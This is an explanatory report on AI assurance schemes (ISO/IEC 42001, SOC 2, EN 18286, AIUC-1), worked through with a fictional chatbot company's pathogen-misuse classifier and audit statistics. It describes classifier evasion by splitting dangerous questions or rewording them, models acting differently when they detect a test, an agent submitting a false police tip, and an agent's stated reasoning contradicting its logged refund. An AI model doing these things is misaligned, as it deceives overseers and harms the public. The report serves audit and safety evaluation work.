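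An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system and does not rate the safety of a model. According to BSI's *Conformity assessment requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems*, certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1 demonstrates that the management system conforms to specified requirements, is effectively implemented, and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". Under ISO/IEC 42001, those objectives must be consistent with the company's AI policy and, "if practicable", measurable, but the standard sets no minimum for any of them.

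Suppose Larkspur aims to catch 70% of harmful conversations and catches 80% in tests. Fenwick, a fictional competitor, aims for 99% and catches 97%. Both companies can hold the same certificate, even though Larkspur's classifier misses 20 of every 100 harmful conversations it examines and Fenwick's misses three. Only Fenwick must consider corrective action, because it missed its own target.

Larkspur has similar freedom over what it measures. If it tests the classifier only on questions that fit into a single message, it can truthfully record a high catch rate and never learn how the classifier handles questions split across several messages. If its objective is to screen 95% of pathogen conversations over the year, the nine-day outage in March won't make it miss the target, because nine days are about 2.5% of a year. Even if those days had been twice as busy as usual, Larkspur would still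 have screened just over 95%.

If Larkspur's public promise to screen every conversation is part of its AI policy, an objective of 95% is inconsistent with that policy, and the auditor could record a nonconformity. Larkspur could then resolve it by raising the objective or weakening the promise.

### The case for certifying a system

Defenders of management-system audits can reply that test results go out of date. If Larkspur tests its chatbot in April and replaces the underlying model in June, nobody knows whether the results still hold. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment when a company proposes a significant change, as well as continued monitoring and correction of whatever goes wrong. A company that does this will keep finding faults after an outside tester has left. The standard's introduction also notes that AI systems that continue to learn change their behaviour during use.

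The argument works well for failures that the company can see. An outage leaves a gap in the logs, which a company will find if it reads them. A split question leaves no such trace, because the classifier judges every message harmless and the monitoring figures look normal. Larkspur will learn of the problem only if someone attacks the classifier or investigates a case of misuse, and under the standard, Larkspur decides how hard to look. Whether certified companies correct themselves more than others do is also an empirical question, which researchers have studied for older ISO standards.

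Certifiers don't present the standard as sufficient by itself, either. Manimbo and Sigman call ISO/IEC 42001 the "governance backbone" and say the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI scheme adds technical rigour. They also describe AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents, as more technical. Schellman sells many kinds of audit and gains when a client buys several, but the division of labour is sensible because a test can establish how well the classifier performs today, while a management system makes somebody responsible for testing it again.

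### How the standard relates to the EU AI Act

Article 17 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk uses include hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Sigman cautions that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act or any other regulation. Europe's standards bodies wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for the Article 17 requirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first standard to support the Act.

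According to a European Commission reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews a finished European standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has legal effect only after this citation, when the law presumes that a company relying on it complies with the requirements it covers. EN 18286 has been cited. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force, after citation, to 14 October.

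The duty doesn't bind companies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The standards body CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without modification, according to the European edition of ISO's *Information technology* (2023). That approval does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the standard must also be cited in the Official Journal. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC was still describing EN 18286 as the first harmonised standard for the Act.

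EN 18286 gives companies less freedom to choose their own aims because it is meant to help them meet legal requirements. That makes the drafting process more important. EU officials attend the drafting committee's meetings but don't write the standards, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, calls for more openness about the process.

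None of this would help much with Larkspur's pathogen filter. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system just because someone could misuse it, so Article 17 would probably apply only if Larkspur sold its chatbot for a purpose such as screening job applicants. Even then, EN 18286 would cover only the quality management system. CEN-CENELEC describes the standard as one of the first building blocks in a wider set that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

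## How auditors test samples of records over a period

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reads a control's records mainly to judge the management system around it. An accountant performing a SOC 2 examination tests the controls themselves, often by checking a sample of the occasions when each one should have run. Sampling works well for a control that either happened or didn't, such as an approval, but much less well for a misuse classifier, which can run every time and still give the wrong answer.

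### Management's claim and the accountant's opinion

SOC 2 belongs to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants. To begin the examination, Larkspur's management would describe the company's system in writing and claim that the description is accurate and the controls are suitable. The accountant would then give an opinion on that claim. Larkspur stays responsible for the claim, since PCAOB's *AT Section 101* defines this kind of work as reporting on something "that is the responsibility of another party". The accountant aims for reasonable assurance that the claim contains no material misstatement, according to *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, a guide to the AICPA's standard.

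The accountant judges the description against one set of criteria and the design and operating effectiveness of the controls against another, the Trust Services Criteria, according to an appendix published by the US Department of Labor (2022). AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2023) covers the five subjects in its title. "Processing integrity" means that a system processes data completely, accurately and on time. Every SOC 2 examination includes security, and the company adds other subjects based on its services and its customers' needs, as the audit firm Tevora explains in *SOC 2 Updates* (2026).

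The criteria describe results, and the company chooses controls to achieve them. For example, one criterion requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software. Larkspur could meet it with a rule that two engineers approve every change.

None of the five subjects covers harm that a customer does to other people. SOC 2 examines whether a company keeps its commitments to the customers who rely on its service, so a public promise to screen conversations about pathogens could easily fall outside the examination. Larkspur could have the classifier examined by describing it as part of the service, or by asking the accountant to apply additional criteria, which the AICPA allows. Someone who wants to know about the classifier should first check whether the report mentions it.

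A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, commonly six or twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and their results. PCAOB's *AT Section 501*, which predates SOC 2, included a separate engagement to examine design alone, in which nobody made any claim about how the controls operated.

A report's dates determine whether it covers the nine days in March when Larkspur's classifier left conversations unscreened. A Type 1 report dated 30 June would not cover them, and neither would a Type 2 report for April to December. Customers can spot a gap between two reporting periods, but companies often fill it with a "bridge letter", their own statement that nothing important has changed, which no accountant tests.

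The accountant can give four kinds of opinion:

| Opinion | When the accountant gives it | What might lead to it at Larkspur |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The claim holds in all material respects | The classifier ran throughout the period, apart from a few brief interruptions |
| Qualified | The claim holds except for a specific material problem | The classifier was out for nine days, but the other controls ran |
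| Adverse | The problems are material and so widespread that the claim as a whole is wrong | The classifier, access approvals and change approvals all failed for months |
| Disclaimer | The accountant cannot get enough evidence for an opinion | Larkspur deleted its logs |

An accountant can give an unqualified opinion despite finding deviations. If Larkspur had screened the stored March conversations a week late, the accountant might have decided that this made up for the outage, given an unqualified opinion and listed the deviation among the test results. The test results are often more informative than the opinion, but the public rarely sees them. SOC 2 reports are only for specified parties who know enough about the system and the service, according to *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy.

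### Asking, watching, reading and repeating

SOC 2 accountants use the same four procedures as financial auditors. Suppose a security manager at Larkspur must approve every request for access to the company's model weights, and Larkspur granted access 400 times last year. The table lists the procedures from weakest to strongest.

| Procedure | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
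| Inquiry | Asks the manager how approvals work | The manager describes the rule, not the practice |
| Observation | Watches the manager handle a request | The manager takes more care with an auditor in the room |
| Inspection | Reads the approval records for a sample of grants | The manager approved requests without reading them |
| Re-performance | Applies the rule to the same requests and compares the decisions | The rule lets in people who don't need access |

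Inquiry is the weakest of the four methods because the auditor relies entirely on what someone says. Observation lets the auditor see the control directly, but only while it is being watched. Inspection of records can cover earlier events, but an approval on file proves only that someone recorded it. Only re-performance, in which the auditor repeats the check, tests whether the manager made the right decision.

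Inquiry is the weakest procedure and also the quickest. The Journal of Accountancy warns that in a rushed or heavily automated SOC 2 report, the accountant may rely too much on inquiry, accepting the client's word on matters that need more thorough work.

Auditors learn less from re-performing a classifier's decision than from re-performing a manager's. If the auditor runs the stored March conversations through the same classifier again, the classifier will mostly return the same verdicts, including the wrong ones. Matching verdicts are good evidence that the logs are genuine. To find out whether the verdicts were right, the auditor needs someone who understands pathogens to read the conversations and judge them without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

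NIST SP 800-53A, a guide to assessing security and privacy controls, divides the work differently, into examining, interviewing and testing. Examining includes both reading records and watching people work. Interviewing means making inquiries. Testing means operating a control under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

NIST's "test" is broader than re-performance because the assessor can try cases that never arose. At Larkspur, an assessor could use a forged approval to request access to the weights, or try the split-question trick on the classifier. NIST doesn't rank the three methods. The assessor decides how rigorously and how widely to apply each one, and NIST calls the levels basic, focused and comprehensive.

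NIST's approach is more useful for a filter that people try to evade, because last year's records may not include the trick someone will use next year. But a test done today doesn't show that the control was running in March, so an auditor who wants to know that still has to check the records.

### What a clean sample shows

An auditor working by hand won't read all 400 access approvals. For a control that runs many times a year, auditors commonly check 25 to 60 instances. If they choose the instances at random and find no deviations, they can work out what to conclude with simple mathematics.

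If p is the true deviation rate, each randomly chosen instance is clean with probability 1 − p, so all n instances are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If 10% of Larkspur's grants lacked approval, a sample of 25 would still be clean with probability 0.9^25, or about 7%. A clean sample therefore makes a 10% deviation rate unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

To find the highest rate that the auditor can't rule out at confidence c, set (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and solve for p:

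p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

For 25 instances at 90% confidence, this is 1 − 0.1^(1/25), or 8.8%. For 60 instances at 95% confidence, it is 4.9%.

| Clean instances | Upper bound at 90% confidence | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 0.76% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.077% | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.00077% | 0.0010% |

The 90% confidence level means that if the true rate were 8.8% or more, a sample of 25 would come out clean at most one time in ten. It is easy to misread as a 90% chance that the true rate is below 8.8%.

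With an upper bound of 8.8%, more than 30 of the 400 grants of access to model weights could have lacked approval, and a thief needs only one such grant to steal the weights.

An auditor can also calculate how many instances to check from the highest deviation rate they would tolerate. The formula is n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), where n is the number of instances, c is the confidence level and p is the deviation rate. Ruling out a 5% deviation rate at 95% confidence takes 59 instances with no deviations, which is why samples of about 60 are common. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 at the same confidence takes 299,572. At 95% confidence, the number needed for a low rate is about 3 divided by the rate.

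A single deviation weakens the conclusion. One in a sample of 25 raises the upper bound on the deviation rate at 90% confidence from 8.8% to 14.7%, and one in a sample of 60 raises the bound at 95% confidence from 4.9% to 7.7%. The auditor may then extend the sample, but must count the deviation already found. These bounds are valid only if the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand, so they don't apply if the auditor keeps sampling until the deviation rate looks acceptable.

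Auditors are supposed to choose the sample size to fit the client's risks. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes firms that use identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests in SOC 2 engagements for different clients. The AICPA calls such work "nonconforming", meaning it materially breaches professional standards. In May 2026 it warned peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, that reading a single engagement file is often not enough to detect the problem. A reviewer who sees warning signs may compare about five engagements led by different partners.

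Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, told the magazine that some firms' reports are the same except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with those firms, so O'Brien has an interest in criticizing them, but a customer can check the claim by comparing two of a firm's reports. If the firm tested 25 instances of every control at both clients, it probably didn't consider what failure rate either client could tolerate.

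### Choosing what to sample from

The formula works only if the auditor draws at random from a complete list. Suppose Larkspur's classifier writes a log entry for every conversation it screens, and the auditor samples from that log. Every entry will have a verdict, however long the classifier was down, because the conversations it never screened aren't in the log. The auditor should sample conversations from a list the classifier doesn't produce, such as the chatbot's server records, and check whether each one has a matching verdict.

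Even with a complete list, a small sample can easily miss a short outage. If the auditor picks 25 days at random from the year, there is a 52% chance that none falls within the nine days in March. With 60 days, the chance is still 19%. An auditor whose sample missed those nine days would find no failures, despite having followed the method correctly.

A computer could find this outage without sampling by counting each day's conversations and verdicts and comparing the totals. Accountants can already use software that connects to a client's systems and collects such evidence automatically, which saves the client from sending dozens of screenshots. In the Journal of Accountancy, leaders of the SOC profession acknowledge this benefit, though they also complain that some vendors promise reports in weeks or hours. Checking every record is better than sampling for determining whether a control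 ran, as long as the auditor confirms that the software is collecting all of them.

Checking whether the classifier's verdicts were correct is much harder, because somebody has to read the conversations. In the earlier example, Larkspur has 100,000 conversations about pathogens in a year, 1,000 of them harmful. The classifier misses one in five of the harmful conversations it examines. It passes 87,498 conversations as safe, and 180 of those are harmful, or about one in 486. An auditor who reads 60 randomly chosen conversations that the classifier passed as safe has an 88% chance of finding no harmful ones.

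The clean sample would support the claim that at most 4.9% of the passed conversations were harmful. That limit is too high to be of much use, since 4.9% of 87,498 is more than 4,200 conversations, four times as many as the harmful ones Larkspur received all year. To measure the catch rate, the auditor needs a set of conversations already known to be harmful, and a random sample of ordinary traffic contains very few harmful conversations.

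Reading everything is unrealistic. At two minutes each, 300,000 conversations would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of full-time work for one person, and Larkspur has only 100,000 a year. If experts read all 100,000 and found no mistakes, they would know that year's error rate exactly, but they couldn't rule out a one-in-100,000 error rate for the same classifier the following year.

### Why auditors test an automated control once

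The first row of the table shows that one clean trial rules out almost nothing. Auditors still often test an automated control only once, and they are right to do so for ordinary software.

Suppose a company's software enforces a rule that two managers must approve any payment above $10,000. A person might forget the rule, but the software will apply it the same way every time until somebody changes the program. The auditor can therefore try one payment with two approvals and one without, and then look for evidence that the program stayed the same. To find that evidence, the auditor tests the company's controls over who can change the software, how the company approves changes and how it keeps the system running.

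The PCAOB lets auditors extend this reasoning from one year to the next, a strategy it calls benchmarking. After testing an automated control, auditors don't have to repeat the test the following year if the controls over changes, access and operations are still effective and the auditors verify that the program hasn't changed.

This reasoning also applies to some of Larkspur's software, such as the code that sends each conversation to the classifier. But a single test covers only one condition. When traffic is light, the classifier responds in time and the code works as intended. In March, the classifier took too long, and the code followed a different instruction and let the conversation through. An auditor who disconnected the classifier in a test environment and sent one message would have found this flaw before the outage.

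Payment software has only a few conditions, so an auditor can list them all. But a classifier responds to the wording of a conversation, and people can word a dangerous question in endless ways. Blocking a question in plain English doesn't show that the classifier will block the same question in another language, in code words or inside a story.

A classifier may also treat the same text differently each time. Some classifiers always give the same text the same score, but one built on a language model that generates text partly at random may block a question once and allow it the next time. If it blocks a particular question 80% of the time, an auditor who tries the question once will probably see it blocked, but a user who tries it three times has a 49% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488).

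The least realistic assumption is that the program hasn't changed. Larkspur may retrain its classifier, adjust the score at which it blocks a conversation, or replace the chatbot whose answers it screens. If the classifier runs on another company's model, the supplier may change that model too. Suppose Larkspur releases a new version every month and the auditor spreads 60 test cases evenly over the year, so that each version gets five. If a version's five cases show no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is 45%. If all 60 cases show no failures, pooling them lowers the bound to 4.9%, but pooling is valid only if the versions performed alike.

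Auditors could reasonably test the release process instead. Larkspur could require every new version to pass a test on a fixed set of several thousand harmful and harmless conversations before it goes live. With only twelve releases a year, an auditor could inspect every record and repeat some of the tests. This replaces a question about a probabilistic control with one that accountants know how to answer. However, the result is only as good as the test set, and an accountant may not notice that the set contains no split questions.

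### What the AICPA has proposed for AI

The AICPA has not yet adopted AI-specific criteria for SOC 2. According to Tevora, the 2017 criteria were still in force in August 2026, with explanatory notes revised in 2022. Two Schellman auditors wrote in *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, updated April 2026) that they had nothing authoritative from the AICPA to cite.

Without such guidance, Schellman would evaluate an AI system much as it evaluates other systems. The firm says that AI systems also have logins, access controls and infrastructure, and that it would need to understand the application's design, data handling and configuration too. This is a sensible way to check whether a stranger could steal Larkspur's model, but is less suited to checking whether the classifier gives correct answers. Schellman says AI often gives a "best guess", and so advises against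 relying on it directly for financial statements.

The AICPA published a draft of new criteria on 28 October 2026, a date given in its press release, which Targeted News Service reproduced. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft reorganises the criteria, merges overlapping ones, removes some and adds requirements in areas that need more attention. It also deals with AI through new "points of focus", the notes under each criterion that describe what a suitable control might include. They cover:

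- AI governance and the monitoring of models
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words a request so as to make a model misbehave
- data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- the management of training data
- disclosure that AI generated an output
- risks from automated decisions.

Two of these apply directly to Larkspur. An accountant who took prompt manipulation seriously would ask whether anyone had tried split questions, and one who looked at model monitoring would ask how Larkspur knows that its latest classifier works as well as the previous one. But the list doesn't include help with weapons or other serious misuse by customers, so Larkspur could still leave its pathogen filter out of the examination.

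Points of focus are also not requirements. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that a company's controls need not address every one, because the company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself. If the AICPA adopts the draft, Larkspur could therefore receive an unqualified opinion without a control for each AI risk on the list.

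The notes may still have some effect. When the AICPA revised its points of focus and other guidance in 2022, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) told clients that they might have to change their controls and disclosures. An accountant with a note about prompt manipulation is more likely to ask about it, and a company without an answer must at least explain why the risk doesn't matter. That should help with gaps in design. But the notes won't give the accountant a minimum catch rate, and none of the published descriptions of the draft mentions one.

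The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. So most SOC 2 reports customers receive in 2027 will probably still follow the 2017 criteria.

*AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in November that the AICPA was seeking comments on a second draft, which updates the criteria for the system description that management writes. The draft could matter as much as the points of focus, since an accountant examines the system that the company describes. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, an announcement for a training session, lists the description among the parts of a SOC report that a company's use of AI may affect, along with risk assessment, monitoring and the skills of the audit team.

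Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA is also working on AI outside SOC 2, through a certification it offers jointly with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Customers can ask Larkspur, without waiting for new SOC 2 criteria, to include the classifier in its system description, choose a reporting period without gaps, and have the accountant inspect the test results for every version released during that period.

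## Testing the AI system itself

An accountant who inspects Larkspur's test results learns only about the tests Larkspur chose to run. An outsider could instead attack the product and count how often its controls fail. This is the main idea behind AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched the standard in 2025. Suppose Larkspur turns its chatbot into an agent by giving it tools for searching the web and sending email, then applies for a certificate.

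### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC reviews the standard every quarter, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements in six areas. It appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a filing to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies.

| Area | Requirements | Example | Outside tests at least every three months |
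|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
| Security | 10 | Filter inputs in real time | Attacks on the system |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs | Harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, and other risks the company has listed |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers | Made-up answers, and misuse of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the system does | None |
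| Society | 2 | Guard against catastrophic misuse | None |

Only six of the 51 requirements call for outside testing. For the rest, the company builds a control or writes a document, and an auditor checks it.

Some requirements are optional, including those on flagging risky outputs for human review and on letting users stop the system while it is working. Each requirement lists controls that a company "should" have and often others that it "may" have, which AIUC calls supplemental. Under the requirement on filtering inputs, a company "should" install an automated filter and "may" measure how often the filter wrongly blocks or passes something. Larkspur could therefore meet this requirement without knowing its misuse classifier's catch rate or false alarm rate, although the quarterly attacks might expose some of what the classifier misses.

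The evidence consists broadly of policies, technical controls and technical tests. AIUC's filing gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The technical controls are settings that restrict which tools the agent can use, a limit on the size or number of its transactions, and a record of every tool it used. In the test, an outsider tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A policy would be the company's written plan for what to do if the agent causes a loss anyway. Only the test shows whether the settings work when someone tries to get around them.

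### Who tests and who audits

AIUC runs the technical tests itself. An outside auditor assesses the company's controls, and AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results of both. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the tests take place every quarter, and a company needs a new audit of its controls every 12 months to stay certified.

According to Schellman's article for the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC looks for gaps in the company's controls, helps the company close them, and then runs the tests. The process takes about four to eight weeks. This help probably makes products safer, but it also means that AIUC tests fixes it advised on.

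Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that an independent accreditation body can check an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, whereas AIUC accredits its own auditors. Schellman was the first auditor it accredited. Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November, and BSI also offers AIUC-1 certification (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Companies seeking a certificate choose their own auditor, and Zeltser worries that auditors competing for repeat business may look less closely at the evidence.

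According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company also decides which of its products count as agents and which tools and data the assessment includes. As under ISO/IEC 42001, Larkspur could leave out the version it sells to businesses.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

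The combination makes sense because each part can find failures that the other is likely to miss. If AIUC attacked Larkspur's chatbot in January and April, its testers would have no reason to notice the March outage, which an accountant could find in the records. The accountant would probably miss the split-question trick, which a competent attacker might discover in an afternoon.

"Comprehensive" is still a strong word for SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together, because SOC 2 lets a company leave its pathogen filter out of the audit, and AIUC-1 requires testing the filter only if the company lists the risk. Customers should also check whether the accountant's opinion covers the results of AIUC's tests or only the SOC 2 controls.

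### What certified companies have disclosed

Certified companies mostly publicise the size of the test. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, says certification involves "thousands of adversarial scenarios" based on real incidents. ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1* (2026), an anonymous wiki and so a weak source, quotes a figure of more than 2,000 scenarios for UiPath, which makes office automation software. KPMG has announced that it is the first of the four largest accounting firms to have a certified AI capability.

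A count of scenarios doesn't reveal how the agent performed. An agent that failed 100 of 2,000 scenarios and one that failed none would both have faced 2,000 scenarios. To interpret the number, a reader would need to know at least:

- how many scenarios the agent failed, and how serious those failures were
- what result counted as a pass, and whether the testers fixed it beforehand
- whether the company could repair a failure and try again
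- which version of the agent the testers attacked.

The standard's requirements for outside testing cover how often tests take place, who is qualified to run them and what records the company keeps, but they don't set a pass mark, such as a maximum failure rate. In AIUC's refund example, the assessment report states the acceptance criteria.

Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from the maker of a certified customer service agent, explains that a company receives a certificate, a badge and an audit report that includes test results. Customers see the badge on the company's website but have to ask for the report. Zeltser recommends also asking for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

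Keeping the scenarios secret makes sense because attackers could learn from them which tricks work, and developers could tune their products to pass them. But this doesn't justify withholding the failure rate, which a company could publish for each type of risk without revealing any scenarios.

### How a test produces a catch rate

Ordinary records contain too few harmful conversations to measure how often the product catches them, so testers build their own collection of harmful and harmless requests. They write a definition of harm, collect or invent cases, and have experts label each one. They then send the cases through the product and count the results.

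If testers send 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 950, the measured catch rate is 95%. If those requests were a random sample of all harmful requests, the true rate would probably lie between 93.5% and 96.2% (a 95% confidence interval). With 95 blocked out of 100, the measured rate would be the same, but the interval would widen to 89% to 98%.

Measuring the false alarm rate takes many more test cases because the rate is so much lower. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a test with 1,000 harmless requests has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms. By the formula that auditors use for clean samples, that result would be consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, which could mean tens of thousands of false alarms a day for a large service.

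Testers must also decide whether to test the classifier alone or the product as a whole. When Larkspur's chatbot doesn't answer a dangerous question, the classifier may have blocked the question, or the chatbot's underlying model may have refused. An outsider who sees only the final response measures both controls together. This is useful for judging the product, but if Larkspur later replaces the model with one that refuses less often, the classifier will have to stop requests that the old model refused during the test. To measure the classifier alone, testers need access to its verdicts.

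Testing the model alone is the opposite mistake. AIUC argues in its filing that assessing the underlying model cannot establish whether a finished agent is properly controlled, because the agent also depends on its instructions, tools, permissions and human approvals. A model that refuses in a laboratory test to send a customer's records to a stranger may send them when it is part of a product that has access to the records and an email account.

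Testers should check what an agent did rather than rely on its explanation. AIUC advises banks to rely on records of the tools an agent used and the results, because the reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. For example, an agent might write that it refused a refund when the payment log shows that it issued one.

### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose Larkspur grows to 10 million requests a day, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier examines every request, catching 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the harmless ones.

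There are 100 harmful requests a day, and the classifier catches 95. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Larkspur therefore gets about 10,100 alarms a day, and fewer than one in 100 is genuine. If c is the catch rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that are harmful, then the share of alarms that are genuine is:

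c × b / (c × b + f × (1 − b))

With these figures, the result is 0.94%. The same classifier looks far better in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| | Test | One day of use |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 9,999,900 |
| Genuine alarms | 950 | 95 |
| False alarms | 1 | About 10,000 |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 99.9% | 0.9% |

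The catch rate and the false alarm rate are the same in both columns, and only the mix of requests differs. A report that "99.9% of alarms were correct" could therefore be true of the test but very misleading about daily use.

If a person spends two minutes on each of the 10,100 daily alarms, nearly all of them false, Larkspur needs about 42 people reviewing for eight hours a day. If it instead blocks every flagged request automatically, it turns away about 10,000 innocent people a day, many of them probably students and biologists. A company facing either problem may be tempted to make the classifier less sensitive, which would lower the catch rate.

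Raising the catch rate to 99% would let Larkspur catch four more harmful requests a day, but still fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

Larkspur could add a slower, more careful check that looks only at flagged requests. If this check keeps 90% of the genuine alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 genuine alarms and 100 false ones remain. Three people could review those in about two hours. However, the overall catch rate falls from 95% to 85.5%, so 14 or 15 harmful requests get through each day instead of five. An auditor who sees only the classifier's 95% would miss this loss, so the test should cover the whole chain of checks.

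### Why test results may not carry over to use

All these calculations assume that the classifier performs as well in use as it did in the test, but there are several reasons to doubt that.

People choose test scenarios, often from past incidents, so the scenarios are not a random sample of real misuse. Drawing on past incidents is sensible, but it leaves out tricks that nobody has noticed. Suppose the 1,000 harmful requests in Larkspur's test consist of ten kinds of trick, with 100 requests each. The classifier stops every request of nine kinds but only half of the tenth, so its measured catch rate is 95%. If real users mostly rely on the tenth kind, the rate in use will be much closer to 50%.

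Attackers also adapt. Even if the ten kinds are equally common at the time of the test, people who fail with one will try another, and those who succeed may share what they learned. If everyone moves to the tenth kind, the catch rate falls to 50% and the number of harmful requests that get through rises from five a day to 50, even though Larkspur has changed nothing. A confidence interval doesn't account for this shift because it covers only random sampling error. The most useful result of an attack test may therefore be the catch rate for the weakest category rather than the average.

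Another weakness of tests with published questions is that a developer can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, so a good score may show only that the model has seen them before. AIUC-1 suggests that testers take industry benchmarks into account and names one with this weakness, ToxiGen, a public dataset of hateful and harmless statements that anyone can use to compare products.

Models and products change too. If Larkspur releases a new version every month and AIUC tests one version each quarter, outsiders never test eight of the year's twelve versions. AIUC-1 partly covers this gap by requiring internal tests before any change that needs formal approval. Its examples of such changes include a new model, an added or removed guardrail, and a 10% change in test performance. A serious decline could fall below that last threshold. If the classifier's catch rate falls from 95%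 to 88%, it drops by only about 7%, but the share of harmful requests it misses more than doubles, from 5% to 12%.

AIUC recommends that financial institutions reassess an agent after many kinds of change, including new tools, new permissions, a different group of users and newly discovered threats. They would usually repeat only the affected tests. This is better than waiting for the next quarterly test, although it depends on someone recognising which tests a change affects. Quarterly testing is already much more frequent than the yearly surveillance audits under ISO/IEC 42001. Checking whether a control keeps working between tests requires monitoring in live use.

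Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Researchers have found that advanced models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and test scenarios tend to contain clues, such as invented company names or an overly convenient chance to misbehave. This can distort the results even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. A model trained on many similar scenarios in which the right answer was to refuse may be more cautious whenever a conversation resembles one of them.

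This problem probably affects Larkspur's chatbot more than its classifier, which only scores text. But the classifier may still recognise a tester's blunt question more easily than a real user's rambling one. Testers can reduce both problems by basing their cases on real conversations and sending them through ordinary accounts, but they can't easily show that the model didn't detect the test.

Agents are also hard to test because nobody can list everything they might do. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police, which a spam filter stopped before it reached investigators. Its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything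 destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. The agent could have passed a test of each of those prohibitions and still submitted the tip.

### Where a document can be enough

Zeltser criticises AIUC-1 because documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas, where assessment depends on judgement. Buyers should therefore ask what testing took place in those areas. Mindgard, which sells tests of AI agents, replies that documents cannot replace the tests needed in the security, safety and reliability areas.

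Mindgard is mostly right about the safety requirements in the July 2026 release. Three of the twelve call for outside tests at least every three months, so a company can't meet them all with documents alone. It can still meet some on paper, such as the requirement to define its risks.

Zeltser's criticism is much stronger for the society area, which does not require outside tests. Its two requirements are that companies "implement or document guardrails" against cyberattacks and against catastrophic misuse, meaning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Larkspur's classifier is meant to prevent the second. The word "or" seems to allow Larkspur to describe the classifier without showing that it works.

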